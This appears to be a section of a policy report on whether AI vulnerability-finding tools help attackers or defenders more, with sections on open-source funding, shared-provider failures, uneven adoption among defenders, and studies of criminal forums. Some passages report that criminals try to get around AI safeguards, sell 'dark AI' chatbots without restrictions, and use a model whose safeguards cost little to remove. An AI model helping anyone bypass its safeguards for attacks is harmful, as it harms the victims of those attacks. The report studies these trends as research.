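The directive exempts open-source software that developers supply outside any business, since otherwise volunteers might stop publishing it. Such a project may have 100 million users but no way to collect one cent from each. Google and others have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers respond to reports of flaws. Anthropic supports it too. Google also helped found Akrites, which is meant to receive reports centrally and provide a team to deal with incidents.

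$12.5 million would pay for 1,250 searches at the price of the FFmpeg search. At Contrast's triage cost, it would pay for sorting the findings from fewer than 100 large programs, with nothing left for repairs. Subsidies therefore probably do more good now if they pay for checking and repair. Some funding for finding flaws has already stopped. In March 2026 the company HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software. The Node.js project then paused its own rewards because it had lost that funding.

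### When everyone depends on the same product

CrowdStrike uses one expert team to protect a great many organisations, which is the arrangement the fixed-cost argument supports. Microsoft estimated that the company's faulty update of 19 July 2024 affected 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, and businesses in many other sectors came to a halt. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

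Sharing a security provider makes failures happen together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own security system, and each system fails once every ten years. About 100 hospitals have a failure in a typical year, and ambulances can take patients to the others. If all 1,000 share a provider whose updates fail once every ten years, the average is still 100 hospital failures a year, but every hospital goes down on the same day. A large provider can afford better testing, and if its updates fail only once in 50 years, the average falls to 20 a year. Each failure still hits all 1,000 hospitals.

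Attackers can exploit the same dependence. Healey cites simulations in which chain reactions became far more likely once 43% of computers had the same exploitable flaw. Using several competing products limits the damage, but each needs its own defence. If the 100 million users split evenly between two products, defending both costs two cents per user instead of one. For the niche program's 1,000 users, adding a second product would raise the cost per user from $1,000 to $2,000. Variety therefore costs the least per user for the most popular software, where a shared failure would also do the most damage.

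Testing is another safeguard. CrowdStrike promised after the outage to release such updates in stages, though this leaves some users waiting for protection. Microsoft has committed to giving customers practical ways to test updates and monitor them in their own systems, but this work takes each customer time.

Shared AI tools could create similar problems. Lohn warns that if one AI model writes a large share of new code, it may repeat the same mistake in many programs. He suggests telling AI programmers to vary their designs, which would be hard to arrange with human programmers. But defenders would then have to search and repair each variation separately, so they would lose some of the savings. Makers that scan with the same model may also miss the same flaws. The low agreement between Contrast's scanners suggests that using different tools would reduce this risk.

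### Software with few users

Golden Gate Institute expects niche and custom software to have more flaws because its makers have less money for security, and is most worried about cases where a valuable target relies on such software. Large companies have this problem too, because a program that a company writes for itself has no other customers to share the cost of securing it. Contrast finds that companies with more than 5,000 employees run several hundred applications and interfaces on average.

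The applications that Contrast monitors have an average of 106 known flaws in code written in-house, 22 of them of high or critical severity. Developers fix 3.4 a month in each application. At that rate, clearing the list would take more than two and a half years even if nobody found another flaw, and AI scanning would make the list longer.

Small makers also have to take people away from other work. The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* describes how the head of Atomicwork, a business software start-up, told its roughly 30 engineers to drop everything and prioritise security after a series of incidents. If an engineer costs $4,000 a week, this would cost about $120,000 a week, regardless of how many customers the company has.

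The most hopeful reply is that AI also lowers the fixed cost. If the cost of the $1 million effort fell to $10,000, each user of the niche program would need to pay $10 instead of $1,000, while each user of the popular program would save less than a cent. Shared tools could help lower the cost. Anthropic now offers qualifying customers the software it used to direct Mythos Preview's searches, and the network equipment company Cisco has published a specification for building a similar system. Custom programs also contain many shared components, so their users benefit when somebody else pays to repair those components.

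Cheaper AI helps the attacker in the same way. If the cost of the exploit fell from $10,000 to $100, an attack on the niche program would break even after 100 victims, whereas before it could never have made a profit. The program's maker would then have to spend $10,000 on security it didn't previously need.

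## Which defenders actually use the tools

The arguments for a defenders' advantage assume, usually without saying so, that everyone who could benefit from an AI tool obtains it, runs it and acts on the results. Some defenders drop out at each step. For example, a software maker that owns a scanning tool but never runs it on its code gains nothing from it. If half of those who could benefit obtain a tool, half of those run it regularly, and half of those fix what it finds, only one in eight ends up safer.

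A defender can also be unable to use an advantage it has, or have little reason to. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting agency, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, their 2025 paper on organisations that lag behind in security. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source toolkit for web applications, announced a serious flaw and released a fix. The US government warned Equifax, and within days its staff patched the systems they knew about, but they missed one old application. Chinese state attackers entered through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice.

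Equifax owned the server, could see its traffic and had the fix. An AI tool that kept an inventory of the network might well have found the forgotten application. But an internal audit years earlier had identified eight weaknesses in how the company patched its systems and recommended automated patching and a complete inventory. Equifax hadn't carried out those recommendations, so it might not have bought or used the AI tool either.

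### Four defenders

The table takes a typical example of four kinds of defender through the main advantages.

| Advantage | Large maker with a security team | Volunteer open-source project | Hospital running bought software | Maker of cheap connected devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private source code | Yes, for most products | No, attackers can read it too | No | Yes, apart from open-source parts |
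| Scanning before release | Yes, repeatedly | Possible, but few hours to check findings | Can only test what it buys | Possible, but delays sales |
| Writing and approving fixes | Yes | Yes, often in spare time | No, except for its own settings | Yes, but may stop soon after the sale |
| Getting fixes installed | Automatic updates or its own servers | Depends on distributors and users | Installs what makers release | Often no way to update |
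| Seeing attacks | On its own services and through customers' reports | Almost never | Yes, if somebody watches | Rarely |
| Controlling the network | Its own, but not its customers' | No | Yes, with exceptions for suppliers | No |
| Early access to stronger models | Often | Can apply, sometimes with free credits | Can apply, but may lack staff to use them | Can apply, but has little reason to |
| Spreading the cost | Over millions of paying customers | Many users, few of whom pay | No | Many buyers, but little profit on each |

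A large software maker can use most of these advantages, and most of the encouraging evidence comes from companies like it. It can't rearrange its customers' networks, but automatic updates partly make up for that.

The volunteer project may have just as many users and has full authority over its code, but its maintainers lack time. According to LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source developers, Daniel Stenberg of curl said that the median number of maintainers per project is one, and that many work on their projects as a hobby. If a sole maintainer has five hours a week and each finding takes two hours to check, they can check about 130 findings a year if they do nothing else on the project. A scan that produces 500 findings would leave 370 unchecked after a year, any of which might be serious.

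The entries on source code and fixes matter most for the hospital, and no amount of spending can change them. The hospital can use its records and its control of the network, but it needs people who understand both, and it pays for them from the same budget as nurses.

The device maker mainly lacks a reason to use the tools. Suppose it earns $3 on each of 100,000 cameras. A $100,000 security review would take a third of its profit, and shoppers couldn't tell the safer camera from the others. Business customers could ask about security, but only 15% of British businesses review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, according to the UK technology ministry's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that buyers may put cost ahead of security when they choose suppliers. A free AI model wouldn't change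 this much, because someone at the company would still have to spend time fixing the flaws it found.

### Why neglected organisations escaped attack

Murphy and Stone call organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge". They argue that studies of whether AI favours attack or defence tend to assume that defenders invest more when threats grow, which Google does but many companies don't.

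Their explanation is that neglecting security used to be a reasonable gamble. Vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers, and almost every step of an attack needed skilled people. Many people with those skills took well-paid software jobs instead, and the risk of arrest deterred others. A company with poor security would therefore probably escape notice, and each year without an attack seemed to justify not spending on security.

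AI makes attacks cheaper, which can turn unprofitable attacks into profitable ones. Suppose an attack on a small company takes $10,000 of skilled labour and has a 10% chance of earning a $50,000 ransom. The average ransom is $5,000 per attack, so the attacker loses $5,000 on average. If AI agents cut the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,500. To make it unprofitable again, the company would have to reduce the chance of success from 10% to below 1%.

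Murphy and Stone also expected AI to let less skilled people attack and to make attackers harder to identify, since investigators often identify them by reused code, working hours and other human habits. They predicted faster exploits, easier searches for vulnerable systems, and attacks on flaws similar to one just patched. In 2025, for example, Chinese state attackers exploited an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint days after the company announced a patch for a similar one. Trailing-edge organisations would therefore have to become faster than today's best defenders.

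Murphy and Stone give several reasons for organisations not to wait until attackers take an interest in them. If attacks rise everywhere at once, every victim will try to hire from the same small pool of experts. Modernising old systems can also take years, and Equifax had spent two years on a security plan without meeting several of its main goals. Customers and the public also bear much of the damage, which gives governments a reason to act even when the company has none.

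### Their advice and their long-run view

Murphy and Stone are more optimistic about the long run. They expect a significant shift towards defence as AI reviews code and system designs before anyone uses them, and they think defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders. They expected the gain from AI review to be small at first, because most code in use predated it and AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

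They also point out that some tools spread more easily than others. Most software uses one of a fairly small number of programming languages, so a tool that reviews one company's code can review another's. But every company's network is different, so a monitoring tool has to be fitted to each one. This makes it harder for the hospital to benefit, since its main advantages are in its network and its records.

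For organisations, they recommend five first steps:

- Give one senior person the authority to change systems and, in rare cases, to put security ahead of other priorities.
- Consider suppliers' security records before buying from them.
- Measure how long patches take to reach every affected machine.
- Use AI to review software written in-house, beginning with anything exposed to the internet.
- Keep a complete list of systems and software.

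Only one of the five requires AI. Equifax would have benefited most from the first and last, because its security and operations staff reported to different executives and communicated badly.

Murphy and Stone want governments to define reasonable security and let people sue companies that fall short of that standard and lose their data. They accept that this would influence large companies more than small ones, which may not know they could be liable. They recommend subsidised or free security audits for smaller organisations. They also suggest public investment in defensive technologies that require little effort from the organisations they protect.

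### How many defenders use AI

The broadest official figures come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nordqvist (2026), in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, reports that in 2025, 26.7% of large businesses used AI to secure their computer systems, compared with 9.6% of medium-sized and 3.7% of small ones. The overall share was 5.3%, up 23% from about 4.3% a year earlier. It is close to the small-business figure because most businesses are small. At that growth rate, it would take almost eleven years for the share to reach half of all businesses.

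Adoption has probably accelerated since then, because models became much better at security work in 2026. Some businesses may also use AI without knowing it, for example in an email filter. But the gap between large and small businesses is so wide that such use doesn't obviously explain it.

Surveys of people who work in security give much higher figures. ISC2 (2025), a professional association, asked 436 of them about AI security tools, and 30% said their teams already used some. The share was 37% in organisations with more than 10,000 employees and 20% in those with fewer than 100. It didn't rise steadily with size, since it was 33% in organisations with 100 to 499 employees but only 20% in those with 500 to 2,499. The public sector had the lowest share of any industry, at 16%, which matters for public hospitals and schools. Among those already using the tools, 70% said the tools made their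 team more effective, but this was their own impression.

Estimates of AI use in later surveys of the profession range from 28% to 83%, largely because the surveys count different things. The 28% in ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down* covers people who had integrated AI tools into their work. The World Economic Forum found that 77% of the organisations it surveyed had adopted AI for security, most often to detect phishing. Tarre's *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed* (2026) reports 83%, but that includes organisations that only plan to adopt it. Companies with no security staff are unlikely to appear in these surveys, so the OECD's figures are the better guide to the typical business.

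Organisations also need skilled people to use the tools they buy. ISC2's workforce study (2025) found that 88% of respondents had seen a skills shortage cause at least one significant security problem in their organisation, and 59% reported critical or significant skills gaps. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that 60% of organisations say their teams lack the right skills, though SANS sells training. According to Tarre, many security professionals say their jobs have become harder while their employers spend more on AI.

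The skills shortage is worst among organisations that can least afford to fix it. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 46% of small organisations lacked security skills, compared with 29% of large ones. Of the organisations that considered their own defences inadequate, 85% lacked necessary people or skills, while 22% of the most resilient organisations saw skills as a major problem.

### Use by open-source maintainers

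Evidence on maintainers comes from much smaller samples. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that six of the ten maintainers who responded in 2026 used AI tools in their work, and five of the ten had a policy on AI-written contributions. These maintainers work on software for quantum computers, a field where people may be unusually willing to try new technology. The figures also aren't specific to security work.

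Programmers who maintain older and more widely used software may be less keen to use AI tools. TianoCore is an open-source project for firmware, the code that starts a computer before its operating system loads. In *An Empirical Study of the TianoCore Community* (2026), 13 members said they still sorted bug reports mostly by hand, with very little help from AI. Many knew of two security tools, CodeQL and HBFA, but none reported using them. Larger teams tended to have better tools and procedures, and that seemed to matter more than members' individual experience.

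Access to a capable model isn't the main obstacle for most projects either. CNCF noted in April that many commercial models could already find vulnerabilities with simple prompts. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI code review improves the code his project accepts, though he also describes the reports that overload it. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security, expects in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that projects that learn to use these tools deliberately will do better than those that ignore them or are overwhelmed. If so, AI will widen the gap between well-staffed projects and the rest, at least for a time.

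### How attackers have adopted AI

Attackers also have trouble with new tools. In the most thorough study so far, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums. They found 97,895 AI-related threads between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a sample running to July 2026.

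Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption of hacking. They saw no credible account of forum members using AI to find new vulnerabilities. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts were available and easier to use. People who could already program saved some time, much as programmers do in ordinary jobs. Criminals had used AI more for spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, where success depends on producing large amounts of text and images.

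Safeguards also slow attackers down. Forum members complained that tricks for getting around them were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Some bought "dark AI" products that supposedly had no restrictions, but the apparent sellers of one admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results. Others ran into usage limits and looked for cheap accounts, which gave scammers the chance to sell them fake access to Claude.

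In 2026, members of the forums began using Claude for programming on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate companies. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it without experience. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* advises governments and companies not to panic.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, found a similar pattern, with people talking about AI mainly when discussing tools and techniques. The stages in which criminals carry out a fraud and collect the money contained only eight AI-related events out of more than 1,000. AI first appeared in those two stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

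These studies show that ordinary criminals also adopt AI slowly, but they provide much less evidence about the most dangerous attackers. Hughes and colleagues looked only at forums that anyone could join, which leaves out states, closed groups and larger criminal organisations. People with a profitable method may also keep it quiet. The researchers reply that a useful method would normally lead to tools and services for sale on the forums, and they found hardly any. But their data end in July, a month before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, whose safeguards cost little to remove. At least some of the obstacles they describe have probably shrunk since then.

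Average adoption is also a poor way to compare the two sides, because one attacker can reach many targets. If 100 hospitals adopt a tool for their own networks, 100 hospitals are safer, but 100 criminals who use AI agents as effectively as the PaperCut attacker would reach 44,000 servers if each reached 440 different ones. Attackers can also tolerate less reliable tools. CNAS points out that those who don't mind collateral damage lose less when an AI system fails. A few early adopters can therefore cause a lot of harm even if most criminals use AI only to write spam.

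### How the 2025 forecast has held up

By late 2026, the evidence supported some of Murphy and Stone's expectations much better than others.

| Expectation | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster exploits | Strong: models can turn published fixes into working exploits within a day |
| Small organisations become worth attacking | Some: about half of the PaperCut victims were schools |
| Less skilled people can attack | Mixed: one man with limited skill broke into at least 14 companies, but most beginners on forums report little benefit |
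| Attackers become harder to identify | Mixed: companies that host models can watch and trace users, but not people running open-weight models |
| Many more attacks across the economy | Unclear: no rise in British data for 2025, but signs of one in 2026 |

The last row matters most for trailing-edge organisations. In the British survey, DSIT found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same as a year earlier. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Most businesses said their worst incident cost them little or nothing.

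This is weak evidence against the forecast because DSIT carried out the survey between August and December 2025. Most of the attacks in it happened before or shortly after Murphy and Stone published their paper, and all happened before the release of Mythos Preview. The survey also includes only attacks that businesses noticed. Among large businesses, 69% reported attacks, compared with 42% of the smallest, which may partly reflect better detection.

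At the end of August 2026, the surge in AI cyberattacks was still mostly a prediction. *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a warning from more than 100 organisations that attacks could soon outpace defenders. Google had by then counted about two-thirds more exploited flaws per month than in 2025, and Britain's NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Neither finding shows how many small organisations suffered serious harm. The next British survey should provide much better evidence on this.

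Some small businesses have improved their defences. DSIT found that 43% of businesses with fewer than ten employees required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), up from 35% a year earlier. But the share of businesses with 10 to 49 employees that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%, undoing the previous year's gain.

### Can others defend them?

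There are three main replies to the worry about organisations that don't use the tools themselves. One is that AI can supply the expertise they lack, as Lohn expects. A model that explains an alert in plain language is cheaper than a security analyst, but organisations currently need expertise to set the tools up. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% named insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security. Similarly, beginners on criminal forums had access to a capable assistant but often didn't know what to ask it. Better agents should reduce this problem for both attackers and defenders.

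Another reply is that security providers can use the tools on behalf of small businesses. DSIT found that 44% of the smallest British businesses had an outside security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. That is far higher than the share of small businesses using AI for security in the OECD's data, so providers could bring the technology to many companies that would never buy it themselves. But more than half of the smallest businesses still have no outside provider. The survey also doesn't show how much each provider does, and one that only checks backups once a month won't stop an attack that takes four hours.

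The third reply is that when a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix protects users who do nothing. This works for self-updating browsers and hosted services, but less well for products that contain another developer's code. After researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, in 2014, people who ran web servers could upgrade quickly. According to Murphy and Stone, users of industrial controllers and other devices with the same flaw had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to release a fix, and some never got one because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

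Many attacks don't depend on a software flaw. Phishing was by far the most common type in DSIT's survey, affecting 38% of businesses, and about half of the businesses that noticed any attack noticed only phishing. Fixing a program's code doesn't stop an employee from being tricked into sending someone a password, though email filters and stronger login methods can help.

### Saxe's case for wide access

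Joshua Saxe, a security industry veteran, draws a more hopeful conclusion from how badly defenders were already doing. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he recalls that when companies he worked for tested their own defences, the testers reached their goals alarmingly often. Organisations had accumulated so many weaknesses that their staff had time for only the most obvious risks.

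Saxe infers that attackers always had enough ways to break in. If a lack of zero-days had been holding them back, AI should already have caused a surge in break-ins, and he saw no such surge. He concludes that attackers had little to gain from AI, while defenders had a great deal to gain. He imagines every human security engineer might one day have a hundred agents that find and fix bugs, correct bad settings and eventually make repairs without help.

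The absence of a flood fits Murphy and Stone's argument equally well. If attackers had plenty of ways in but too few skilled people to use them, extra zero-days would make little difference, while agents that can carry out whole attacks would help them a lot. Saxe was responding to the US restrictions on Mythos in June 2026, when such agents were less widely available than they are now. He also says he would support restricting a model if the evidence ever justified it.

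Saxe thinks better models won't be enough, and that the hard part is building systems that turn a model's abilities into reliable defence. He expects this to happen only if developers open their models to as many defenders as possible. He compares restrictions on access to earlier fears about encryption, fuzzing and Metasploit, which he believes all helped defenders more than attackers.

People who say AI will defend "us" often don't say who that includes. Saxe's list of defenders consists of security engineers, open-source enthusiasts, hackers who attend conferences, and university researchers, all of whom already know something about software or security. A school without such a person gains nothing directly from access to a stronger model, even a free one, but still faces attackers who use that model.

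Such a school could benefit later if the people on Saxe's list build products that it can use without expertise. Large companies could also help directly. In a small World Economic Forum survey of experts, 34% said that their organisations gave smaller or poorer partners formal support, such as training or services. But AI will most likely reach the school as a feature in an update to software it already has. That requires no decision or extra staff, but the Forum warns that it makes it harder for organisations with few resources to understand and control what the AI does.
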